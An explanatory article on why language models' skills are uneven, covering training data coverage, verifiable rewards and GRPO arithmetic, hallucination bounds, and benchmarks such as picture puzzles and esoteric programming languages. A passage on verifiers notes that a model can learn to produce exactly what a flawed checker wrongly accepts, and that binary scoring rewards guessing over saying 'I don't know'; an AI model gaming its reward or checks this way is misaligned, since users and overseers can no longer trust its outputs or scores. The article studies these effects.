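# Why AI competence is uneven: training data, checkable rewards and reinforcement learning

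## What an uneven capability profile is, and how language models are trained

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that learn to produce text by training on very large collections of it. Their competence varies greatly between kinds of task, in ways that do not match what people find hard. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. Most explanations are based on training: what text a model learned from, which of its answers a computer could check, and how developers used those checks.

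Two publications from one week in November 2026 show the range. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had worked with Anthropic's model Claude, and the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct.

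Four days after the proof, researchers at Google published a test of elementary questions in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Models from several companies fail both. Across all 544 prompts, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and close variants of a question.

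These results come from different models working under different conditions. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes press coverage reporting that Alpöge guided Claude for months, but that most of the 377 mathematical results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. For the exam, Kelly and colleagues deliberately looked for questions that models fail, keeping a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The scores are therefore a poor measure of how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The top five models also scored 100% when one success was enough, so many of their errors come from inconsistency rather than missing skills.

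Models fail almost completely at some other tasks that people find easy. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses 85 picture puzzles, such as following a rope through its crossings or counting the cloth patches that match a template. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. The test has only five puzzles of each of 17 types, but a gap of 85 points is far too wide to be explained by sample size. The results cover models available in July 2026.

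### Capability profiles and the human reference

A capability profile is a model's level of performance in each of a chosen set of domains or skills. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes profiles of cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, profiles of practical skills such as writing and coding, and profiles of the tasks people give to deployed models. Psychologists' leading schemes of cognitive ability have ten to twenty top-level categories, while one European list of occupational skills has about 14,000. Averaging over very broad categories can hide a large gap in performance, but a profile with very narrow categories is hard to read.

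People are also better at some tasks than others, both individually and on average. Most adults recognize a familiar face at once, but few can multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads. Jaggedness therefore means unevenness relative to a human reference. Under Morris and colleagues' definition, a model is smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern, even if it beats or trails people by the same margin on every task. A model with identical raw scores for recognizing faces and for mental multiplication would be jagged, because human scores on those two tasks are so far apart. Morris and colleagues also show how to summarize a whole profile as one number, a jaggedness index.

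The reference can be the average adult or a group of experts. A model that writes working programs looks superhuman beside the average adult, who cannot program, but may look ordinary beside a professional. A model's profile can also look quite different with tools than without them. When Zhang and colleagues tested coding agents that could write and run their own image-analysis programs, the agents solved between 24.7% and 50.6% of the picture puzzles.

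Comparing AI systems with people also explains why jaggedness surprises users. In people, skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks, so an employer who learns that a job applicant can prove theorems can safely assume that the applicant can count mugs. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* observes that this kind of inference fails for AI systems.

### Origin of the terms

In 1988, as Morris and colleagues recall, the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that high-level reasoning took computers little computation compared with low-level perception. The term "jagged" came later, in September 2023, when Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues posted *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a field experiment on how AI affected consultants' productivity and the quality of their work. They described a "jagged technological frontier", where AI does some tasks easily but cannot do others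 that seem about as difficult.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote of "jagged intelligence" in a social-media post of 25 July 2024. His example was a leading model that gave the wrong answer when asked which is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9. According to O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Ethan Mollick, one of Dell'Acqua's co-authors, replied within three minutes with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it. The 2023 paper's phrase describes the boundary of what AI can do for a worker, while Karpathy's refers to the model itself.

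### How developers train a language model

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A separate program then adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of the connections in its network, to make the actual next token more probable. For example, after "the capital of France is", the adjustment favors "Paris". OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had about 175 billion weights.

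Nothing in pretraining marks an answer as right or wrong. The model learns to continue text as the people who wrote it would have, including their mistakes. Training adjusts the weights each time a method appears, so a method that appears only twice has hardly any effect compared with one that appears in thousands of textbooks and forum posts.

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. All later training is called post-training. Usually, developers first collect good answers to sample requests and train the model to predict them token by token, as in pretraining. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a score (the reward), and the training program makes high-scoring answers more probable. For the early chatbots, people gave the scores. The Yale Review describes workers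 who pick the best of several responses to a prompt, and whose choices guide further training. Human judgment of this kind is slow and expensive.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, puts a verifier in the place of the human judge. A verifier is a program or model that decides whether an answer is correct. Suppose the problem is 17 × 24 and the verifier holds the answer, 408. The model writes four attempts:

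- 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, which makes 408.
- 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, which makes 398.
- 10 × 24 = 240 and 7 × 24 = 168, which makes 408.
- 17 × 25 = 425, less 25, which makes 400.

The verifier compares each final number with 408 and returns rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, which average 0.5. In a common version of the method, the training program subtracts that average from each reward, so the two correct attempts get +0.5 and the two wrong ones get −0.5. The program then shifts the weights slightly to make the model more likely to write the steps of the correct attempts and less likely to write those of the wrong ones. Then it moves on to another problem.

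This step requires no human-written solution and takes almost no effort to repeat. But the verifier checks only the last number, so a lucky guess earns the full reward and a sound method with a slip in the final addition earns none. If all four attempts had failed, every reward would have equaled the average and the weights would not have changed.

Repeating the procedure over many problems changes how a model works as well as how often it is right. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that models under RLVR develop "strategies that look like 'reasoning' to humans": they break a problem into intermediate calculations and go back and forth between approaches. A reasoning model is one trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of such steps before it answers. Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* names OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, as the first demonstration of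 an RLVR model. According to the review, RLVR added so much capability for its cost that laboratories gave it computing power they had meant for pretraining. Models stayed about the same size in 2025 but went through much longer reinforcement learning.

### Three proposed causes, and why they coincide

One proposed cause of jaggedness is data coverage, meaning that a model does well where its training material is plentiful and varied, and badly where it is thin. A second is checkability, meaning that a model does well where a computer can judge its answers, because it can practice on a large scale only on such tasks. A third is that reinforcement learning, which uses these checks, may improve the skills it rewards but do little for others.

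Of the three, checkability has the best-known statement, Karpathy's *Verifiability*, which lists what a task needs before a model can practice it. The model must be able to start again after each failure and make a large number of attempts, and an automatic process must be able to reward each attempt. Mathematics and code meet all these conditions, and Karpathy argues that this is why models improve at them so fast, possibly past the best human experts. Creative work, strategic work, and tasks that mix knowledge of the world with common sense do not meet them, so models have to learn these by imitation or by generalizing from something else.

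The problem with this argument as an explanation is that mathematics and code have the other advantages too. The web contains enormous amounts of both. A program can compare an answer with a key, or run software tests, at almost no cost. AI companies also invest heavily in both subjects. Karpathy later took this into account. The *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026), which Karpathy had a language model write from the transcript of a talk and then posted, gives a rough formula in which peaks of capability depend on the product of verifiability, training attention, data coverage and economic value. Its example is chess, at which GPT-4 may have improved because OpenAI put much more chess into its training data, rather than because its general intelligence had grown. Any of the four factors could likewise explain why a model excels at mathematics.

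The causes also strengthen one another. Reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to reward, so it works best where pretraining has already made the model partly competent. Developers can also use the solutions that a verifier accepts as new training text, so checkable tasks gain more training data. Investment pays for more data and more ways to check answers.

Tasks in which the factors occur separately are therefore more informative than another high score in mathematics. Literary essays are abundant but have no automatic check. The picture puzzles of Zhang and colleagues are the reverse case. A program generates each puzzle together with its answer, so a developer could reward attempts at them without limit, yet models fail them. Models do not improve at a task just because it could have a verifier. Developers have to train them on it, or skill has to carry over from something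 they did train on.

Some of the failures on those puzzles may have little to do with the three causes. Current models encode an image once, as a fixed series of tokens, whereas a person keeps looking back at it. If this difference causes the failures, the problem is in the model's design, and different training may not fix it. Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues recorded, so many of the most striking failures at easy tasks may also come from the model's design. Text-only tasks are a cleaner test of the effects of training.

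Morris and colleagues suggest that more, or different, pretraining data might make a model's capability profile more even, and that RLVR might make it less even by pushing the model toward specific goals. They present both as possibilities to measure. Of the several kinds of relevant evidence, training experiments test cause and effect most directly, but researchers can seldom run them on the largest models, whose unevenness most needs explaining.

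| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Work out which skills a training method should strengthen | That a mechanism is enough to produce unevenness | Real models may not fit the assumptions |
| Tests of data coverage | Give a model common and rare forms of the same task | That familiarity matters when the underlying task stays the same | Companies rarely publish their training data, so researchers must estimate what is rare |
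| Training experiments | Change one part of training and measure skills before and after | That the change caused a gain or a loss | Most use smaller models and shorter training |
| Comparisons of released models | Set a reasoning model beside its predecessor or sibling | What happens at full commercial scale | Several things usually change between releases |
| Statistics across many models | Analyze scores over many models and dates | Whether skills rise together, and how profiles shift over time | A correlation does not identify its cause |

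## The theory of why training gives uneven skill

Written text mentions a few things very often and most things rarely. Thousands of web pages give Albert Einstein's birthday, while a retired schoolteacher's may appear only in an obituary. Statisticians call this a long-tailed distribution. Collecting more text does not remove the tail, because the added text also mentions new people and events. Kalai and Vempala (2023) note in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that in many long-tailed distributions, the share of items that appear exactly once stays about the same as the collection grows.

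### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala proved that some models must make errors because of this tail. Their theorem covers arbitrary facts, which no rule determines. For example, nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. But a model that has learned the rule for comparing numbers can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that pair.

The proof relies on an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing: the chance that the next item in a sequence will be new is roughly the share of items so far that have occurred exactly once. Suppose a training text contains ten birthday statements, five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie and one each about two schoolteachers. Two of the ten occur once, so about 20% of future birthday statements should concern someone new. (A real estimate needs far more than ten items.)

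Pretraining pushes a model toward calibration, which means that its probabilities match real frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. If a calibrated model were trained on the ten statements, about 20% of its birthday statements would be about people outside the text, because real writing has about that share. The model has no information about those people, so it would get almost all of their birthdays wrong. About a fifth of its birthday statements would therefore be plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations, even though every statement in its training text was true.

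Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound, which holds with at least 99% probability for a training set of n documents, is:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible false ones) − 7/√n

The bound is useful only when false alternatives far outnumber true facts. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the third term is 300/364, or 82 percentage points, which makes the bound useless. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that works for birthdays, because the corresponding term is only 2/364, about half a percentage point. This version also covers models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The paper also proves that a calibrated model can come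 close to that minimum.

The newer proof relates a model's error rate when writing statements to its error rate when judging whether statements are true. If the model judges a mixture of half true statements and half random false ones, its error rate when writing is at least roughly twice its error rate on that mixture. Spelling follows patterns, so models recognize misspellings and avoid them. Birthdays that don't appear in the training text follow no pattern, so a model misjudges them half the time and gets nearly every one wrong when writing. *Innovation* (2026) extends the argument to show that if any facts are missing from the training text, a calibrated model must give some probability to statements outside that text, and very probably a fixed fraction of that probability falls on false ones.

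All these results concern base models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program never hallucinates if it answers only from a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program is not calibrated, and post-training can also move a model away from calibration. But scoring a correct answer 1 and everything else 0 discourages "I don't know", because a guess might earn the point. Kalai and colleagues make this argument about benchmarks, and it applies equally to a verifier that gives the same scores during reinforcement learning.

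Frequency also doesn't explain failures at tasks that follow a rule. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Models receive such a word as a few tokens, for instance "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells the word out and counts correctly. Kalai and colleagues therefore attribute the miscounts more to DeepSeek-V3 being a weaker model than to a lack of examples. The seen-once result explains uneven knowledge much better than uneven skill.

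### Gaps between covered tasks

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans applies a similar idea to tasks in general. He places tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task's correct answer is a number, and the answers drift randomly along the line, so distant tasks can have very different answers. The AI model has the right answer at scattered points, which represent what training covered. Between two such points, its best guess lies on a straight line between the two known answers.

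The uncertainty of that guess is ab/(a + b), where a and b are the distances to the nearest covered points on either side. It is zero at a covered point and largest in the middle of a gap. Halfway across a gap of length 2 it is 0.5, and halfway across a gap of length 8 it is 2. Two tasks that look alike to a user can therefore get answers of very different quality if only one of them is close to a covered point.

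Users also encounter large gaps disproportionately often, because large gaps contain more tasks. Gans compares the line to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 meters and 8 meters, for an average of 5 meters. Someone crossing the bridge spends 20% of the walk on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the span underfoot averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters over the walk. If the covered points fall completely at random, the gap around a typical task is twice as long as the average gap.

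Doubling the density of the supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 meters. Every span is safer, but the walker still spends 80% of the time on the long ones. Gans offers this as a reason surprising failures persist while average scores rise.

That conclusion assumes that new training material is distributed as randomly as the old. Adding examples where coverage is thin would make the profile more even, while adding them to well-covered subjects would make it less even. Gans's model also gives every part of the line the same expected coverage, so all the unevenness comes from chance. Real training text covers some subjects densely and others barely at all, which should produce larger differences. The model also doesn't include which tasks people find easy, and a gap will surprise people only if it contains such tasks.

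### What a group of attempts can teach

In pretraining, a model can learn only from examples that someone has already written. Reinforcement learning removes that requirement but has one of its own, which is easiest to see in group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, open-source developers have adopted this method widely. It needs less memory than its predecessor, which used a second model to predict rewards. As in the multiplication example above, the model writes a group of G answers to one problem, the verifier scores each 1 or 0, and the training program subtracts the group's mean from each score. GRPO adds a step in which the program divides each result by the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of their spread. The size of the final figure determines how strongly the program raises or lowers the probability of that answer's steps.

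A correct answer counts for more when correct answers are rare. Suppose one of eight answers is correct. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the correct answer gets +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If four of the eight are correct, each correct answer gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1.

A group with identical scores teaches the model nothing, whether it contains eight failures or eight successes. For a model that solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, all G answers are correct with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a useful group is therefore 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight:

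| Success rate p | Chance that a group is useful | Average attempts per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | about 1,000 |
| 1% | 7.7% | about 100 |
| 5% | 34% | 24 |
| 50% | 99% | 8 |
| 95% | 34% | 24 |

Larger groups do not reduce the compute needed to find rare successes. When the chance p that an answer succeeds is small, the chance that a group of G answers is useful is close to G × p. Generating eight times as many answers per group therefore gives about eight times the chance of a useful group, but takes eight times the compute. If p is zero, no number of attempts will help.

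Suppose two tasks have equally good verifiers, but the base model solves one 5% of the time and the other 0.1% of the time. The model looks hopeless at both to a user, but the easier task produces 42 times as many useful groups. Each useful group also tends to raise the success rate, which makes the next group more likely to be useful. After the same amount of training, the model may be excellent at the easier task and still hopeless at the harder one. The benefit of checkability therefore depends on data coverage, because reinforcement learning needs a base model that sometimes succeeds as well as a verifier, and what a base model can do depends largely on its training text.

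Developers can raise a low success rate before reinforcement learning starts. Beren Millidge's *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes "mid-training", an extra stage of ordinary next-token training on material that resembles the target behavior. Web text contains few records of anyone doing a long computer task step by step, so developers add them at this stage. They can also begin reinforcement learning with easy problems and let the skill carry over to harder ones. The table treats each problem in isolation, so it overstates the barrier. Finding out how far training overcomes it requires experiments that measure which problems improve.

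### Can checkability be a law?

Karpathy bases the argument about verifiability on a comparison between neural networks and older software. In the 1980s, Karpathy writes, the best predictor of whether a computer could take over a job was whether someone could specify the work as fixed rules, as with typing or bookkeeping. For neural networks, Karpathy argues, the best predictor is whether a computer can verify the result.

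The AI researcher Jason Wei turned this kind of reasoning into a forecast in 2025, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Under the "verifier's law", training AI for a task gets easier in proportion to how easily a person or program can check the results, and AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to check. Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
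- A check takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at once.
- The result of a check closely follows the quality of the solution.
- Solutions can receive graded scores, so that a program can rank them.

A Sudoku solution has the first four of these, while a new diet has almost none, since anyone can propose a diet in a sentence but testing its benefits takes years.

How easily a task can be checked also depends on what has been prepared beforehand. Wei notes that reading code to see whether it works is slow, but a good set of tests makes the check quick. *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes coding tasks that come with their own tests from competition problems that a program can mark only if it has the correct answer. Training that relies on an answer key is limited to problems that someone has solved, or that a program generated along with their answers. Lean can check a proof without an answer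 key, so a model can also practice on theorems that nobody has proved.

Wei's evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check, and AI has solved most of them so far. But Wei also observes that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The benchmark record therefore contains few tasks that are hard to check, so it cannot show that AI does worse on them.

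By the arithmetic of GRPO, a check's speed and cost matter most when successes are rare. At a success rate of 0.1%, a training program needs about 1,000 checks for each useful group. A single computer can finish them in 17 minutes if each takes one second, but they are impractical if each requires a year-long trial or an expert's afternoon. Some checks depend on one particular person. A commentary from O'Reilly describes how the programmer Tim Bray read an AI-written biography of himself and found subtle errors that nobody else would have noticed. At a success rate of 50%, eight checks are enough, so a slow check may be tolerable. Further speed helps little once the check is much faster than writing the answer, which can take a reasoning model thousands of tokens.

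Random errors by a verifier matter most when the model rarely succeeds. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and, at random, 1% of wrong ones. When the model succeeds 50% of the time, about 99% of the accepted answers are correct. When it succeeds 0.1% of the time, only about 9% are. Training still moves in the right direction on average, because the verifier is a hundred times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one, but progress is slow. Errors with a pattern do more harm, since the model can learn to produce exactly what the verifier wrongly accepts. Even an accurate test can measure too little. In the 2026 talk, Karpathy complains that models write code that works but is bloated, copy-pasted and brittle, and suggests that training includes no adequate reward for elegance. Ordinary software tests check whether a program runs correctly, so ugly code can pass them.

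Graded scoring is the least necessary of the properties. Wei concedes that most benchmarks lack it, and Millidge notes that developers get excellent results from pass-or-fail rewards, even when many attempts fail for trivial reasons such as not putting the answer in a box. Grades help most where the base model is weak. If a model writes eight programs for a task and all of them fail, pass-or-fail scoring gives them the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. If some of them pass one or two of ten tests and others pass none, graded scoring gives them different scores, which training can use.

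Wei's law has counterexamples in both directions. Models still fail at some tasks that are trivial to check. Karpathy said in the talk that leading models, when asked whether to drive or walk to a car wash 50 meters away, may recommend walking, even though the car has to be there. He also repeatedly asked a model to shorten the code of a small program for training language models, and it could not, although a computer can easily measure the code's length and test whether it still works. His explanation is that models become good at a skill only if it is "verifiable" and "labs care" about it. Models' success rate at factoring very large numbers is also effectively zero, although anyone can confirm the factors by multiplying them. Wei's law exempts tasks that are impossible to solve, which makes it hard to refute, since its defenders can always say that a task models failed was impossible.

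Models have become good at some tasks that no program can grade. GPT-4 wrote fluent essays well before developers used RLVR on a large scale. Wei's forecast that AI will eventually solve the easily checked tasks may still come true, but the claim that skill is proportional to how easily a task can be checked is wrong, because pretraining provides a great deal of skill without any verifier.

### How much information a reward carries

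Models may also learn more narrowly from rewards than from text. The philosopher Toby Ord argues this in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) by counting bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from each token of training text. Once pretraining is well under way, the model can partly predict the next token, and Ord estimates that about 3 bits of information are left in it.

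A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, and the model may have to write more than 10,000 tokens to receive it, which works out to less than 0.0001 bits per token. For long tasks that take a million tokens, Ord concludes that reinforcement learning provides roughly a millionth as much information as pretraining for the same amount of computing. The reward can carry a full bit only when the success rate is 50%. The maximum falls to 0.29 bits at 5% and about 0.01 bits at 0.1%. Rewards therefore carry the least information when the model almost always fails or almost always succeeds, which is also when GRPO has few useful groups.

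Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits, and a model may learn less than the limit from either kind of training. Graded rewards could carry more than one bit. Some information is also more useful. Whether a task succeeded is nearly always relevant to that task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment is worth little.

If rewards carry so little information, the success of reasoning models needs an explanation. Ord hypothesizes that reinforcement learning gives great depth in the areas it targets and little breadth elsewhere. Ord cites game-playing systems from the AI company DeepMind. Its Go program was far better than any person but could not play tic-tac-toe against a child, and training a system on one Atari game usually made it harder for the system to learn another. Pretraining, by contrast, taught models about thousands of subjects that developers had not specifically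 targeted, from fashion advice to the politics of the Ming dynasty. As reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training, Ord expects fewer unplanned abilities and expects gains on targeted benchmarks to be weaker evidence of general skill.

Millidge at first accepted this reasoning, but the 2026 essay offers the best reply to it. In practice, reinforcement learning often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance within hundreds or thousands of training steps, and sometimes brings large gains in ten. Pretraining never works that fast. Millidge argues that pretraining supplies far more bits, but most of them concern things other than success at the task. Next-token training adjusts the weights to predict every token in a long solution, even though few of them decide whether it succeeds, while a reward depends only on success.

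One comparison supports this. Developers can let a model attempt problems, then train it to imitate its successful attempts token by token. As in reinforcement learning, the model generates the text itself, but every token now provides information. If the number of bits determined how well training works, this method should easily outperform reinforcement learning. Millidge reports that it does worse, but the essay gives no measurements and Millidge labels it speculative.

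Millidge's reply disputes that reinforcement learning is inefficient but agrees that its effects are narrow. Millidge expects a large gain on the rewarded task and little effect, or a slight loss, on others, because the training objective covers only a few tasks. On this view, pretraining seems to generalize further only because predicting varied text amounts to practicing an enormous range of small tasks.

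Neither argument settles how far a skill will carry over, because we can't tell from the number of bits what they change. A few bits could strengthen a habit of checking each step, which would help in law as much as in algebra, or a trick that works for one type of equation. Ord's game-playing systems are a weak guide here because they started with no general knowledge. A language model starts reinforcement learning with a great deal of it, and may need only a small adjustment to use it better.

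In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, Shu and Peng Wei (2026) use a mathematical model to prove that if training concentrates its weight changes on a few capabilities, those capabilities improve more than the rest. This follows almost directly from their assumption that a capability improves roughly in proportion to its share of the changes. A more useful part of the model is a coupling coefficient for each pair of capabilities, which is positive if a change that improves one also improves the other, and negative if it makes the other worse. Concentrated training produces the most uneven profile when the couplings are weak or negative. Researchers can estimate the coefficients by training on one subject and testing on others.

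Ord and Millidge also imply different remedies. If narrowness comes mainly from the small range of rewarded tasks, spreading the same number of attempts over many subjects should make a model's skills more even. If it comes from the scarcity of information, each added subject will need extensive training of its own, and spreading the attempts will produce only small gains in each subject.

### Predictions that separate the accounts

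Two kinds of domain would distinguish between the proposed causes. Literary criticism has plenty of text but is hard to check. A newly invented programming language has no text about it, but a computer can immediately run tests on any program written in it. The table shows what each account predicts on its own.

| Main cause | Literary criticism | Programs in the new language |
|---|---|---|
| Data coverage | Good straight after pretraining, and better with more text | Poor, even with a verifier, until examples enter the training text |
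| Checkability | Behind mathematics and code, however much text exists | Good, once the model can practice |
| Concentrated reinforcement learning | About where pretraining left it, or slightly worse, as training on other subjects grows | Good only if developers train on this language or a closely related one |

The GRPO calculation gives a more specific prediction for the new language. If it resembles Python closely enough for the base model to write a working program once in a hundred attempts, about 100 attempts will yield a useful group, and practice should improve the model quickly. If nothing the model writes ever runs, practice should have no effect until developers supply worked examples. A small amount of text would then make a very large difference, but only in combination with the verifier, which none of the three causes would predict alone.

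Skill that comes from data coverage should already be present in the base model. Testing a model before and after reinforcement learning can therefore distinguish that skill from skill added by practice, which a single score at release can't do.

Literary criticism is harder to use as a test because researchers need some way to grade it. If a grader is cheap and reliable enough to compare models, developers can also use it as a source of rewards, which makes the domain checkable. Karpathy accepts that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, and suggests a panel of model judges for writing. Rubric rewards are a similar attempt. If the grader is poor, a model's apparent weakness at criticism may be partly due to grading errors. A fair comparison would therefore need expert readers who don't know which model or person wrote each essay.

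## Tests of training data: common and rare forms of the same task

If data coverage causes uneven skill, a model should be better at a common form of a task than at a rare form that takes the same work. The early tests of this idea used models whose training text was public. Researchers counted how often an item appeared in that text and compared the counts with the models' accuracy.

### Frequency and accuracy in earlier models

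In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Razeghi, Logan and colleagues tested several GPT-style models on arithmetic problems such as multiplication and unit conversion. They counted how often the numbers in each problem occurred in the Pile, the public text collection the models were trained on. The models were consistently more accurate with frequent numbers. In some cases, accuracy was over 70 percentage points higher for the most frequent 10% of terms than for the least frequent 10%. One model, GPT-J, was over 20 points better at multiplying by 24 than by 23. The same written method works for both numbers, so a model that had learned it should do about equally well on both.

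In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues (2022) compared common and rare facts by counting the training documents that mention both a trivia question's subject and its answer. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and over 55% when there were around 10,000. Larger models did better on rare facts, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer the rarest questions well. Accuracy depended less on these counts when a model could look up documents before answering.

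Accuracy can also depend on how probable the correct answer is as a piece of text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which each letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, although decoding takes the same steps in both cases. The "embers" are the traces that training in autoregression (predicting each token from the ones before it) leaves in tasks that have little to do with prediction.

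McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests on OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). It did much better than its predecessors, especially on rare variants of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But on all four tasks where they varied how probable the answer was as text, o1 was still more accurate when the answer was more probable. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable.

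Outside researchers can't repeat these counts for the leading models of 2026 because the developers don't publish their training text. Ordinary benchmarks are little help either. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue in their review, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that current evaluation practices obscure how models perform on rare items. Recent studies therefore estimate rarity from public evidence, such as the number of code repositories in a programming language or a human language's share of the web.

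### Rare tasks may also be harder

A correlation between frequency and accuracy doesn't prove that exposure matters. Small and round numbers are common in text, but they are also easier to multiply. Probable messages are easier for people to decode, since someone who has worked out "the cat sat on the m" can guess the rest.

Kandpal and colleagues dealt with this problem for facts in two ways. They compared models with people who could consult the relevant Wikipedia page. The people were most accurate on questions with few relevant documents, where the models were least accurate, so the rare questions were not harder in general. They also trained one model on a large web collection and another on the same collection without the documents relevant to certain questions. The second model did worse on those questions. This is direct evidence that exposure causes factual knowledge, but it doesn't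 show whether skills depend on exposure in the same way.

Testing a skill requires a problem that stays the same while its form changes from common to rare.

### The same programs in obscure languages

Adding two integers is the same problem in any programming language. For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 short problems, from printing "Hello World" to finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. They asked leading models to solve them in Python, JavaScript and five "esoteric" languages, which programmers invented as jokes or challenges and which almost nobody uses for real work. Brainfuck has only eight single-character commands, which move along a tape of memory cells and change the numbers in them. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. A Shakespeare program is a play whose characters calculate by exchanging compliments and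 insults.

GitHub, the largest public site for sharing code, has about 685,000 repositories tagged as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript. The best score in any of the five esoteric languages was 9 out of 80, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, whose programs run in four directions across a grid. All nine were among the 20 easiest problems, and no model solved a harder problem in any of the five.

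The models had full documentation for each language in their prompts. Adding three worked examples raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points, a difference small enough to be chance. Allowing more attempts helped slightly. GPT-5.4's success rate on Befunge-98 rose from 5.0% with one attempt to 8.8% when one success in eight attempts was enough. At these rates, reinforcement learning would have very few successes to reward.

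Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap mainly to scarce training text, but the languages they compare differ in difficulty as well as familiarity. Brainfuck has no named variables or functions, so people find it hard too. The repository counts also don't match the order of the scores. Models did best in Befunge-98, which has 86 repositories, and solved nothing in Whitespace, which has 125. Sharma and Chopra reply that models solve olympiad problems and open research questions in mathematics, so difficulty alone can't explain single-digit scores. But a model may be able to solve such problems and still lose track of which memory cell holds which number. Sharma and Chopra accept that settling the cause would take a controlled experiment, in which models are trained on different amounts of an invented language whose syntax is no more complex than that of a familiar one.

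Tools close most of the gap for the strongest models. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave six coding agents the same 80 problems in four of the languages. An agent could edit files, run its programs as often as it liked, keep its files from one problem to the next, and submit up to three answers per problem. Putting the two studies together shows how much GPT-5.4's score in Brainfuck depends on the conditions:

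| What GPT-5.4 could do | Problems solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Write Brainfuck from the documentation, one attempt | 2 |
| The same, with three worked examples | 2 |
| Revise its program up to five times after seeing test results | 5 |
| Work as an agent, but write all Brainfuck directly | 29 |
| Work as an agent by any method | 79 |
| Write Python instead, one attempt | 80 |

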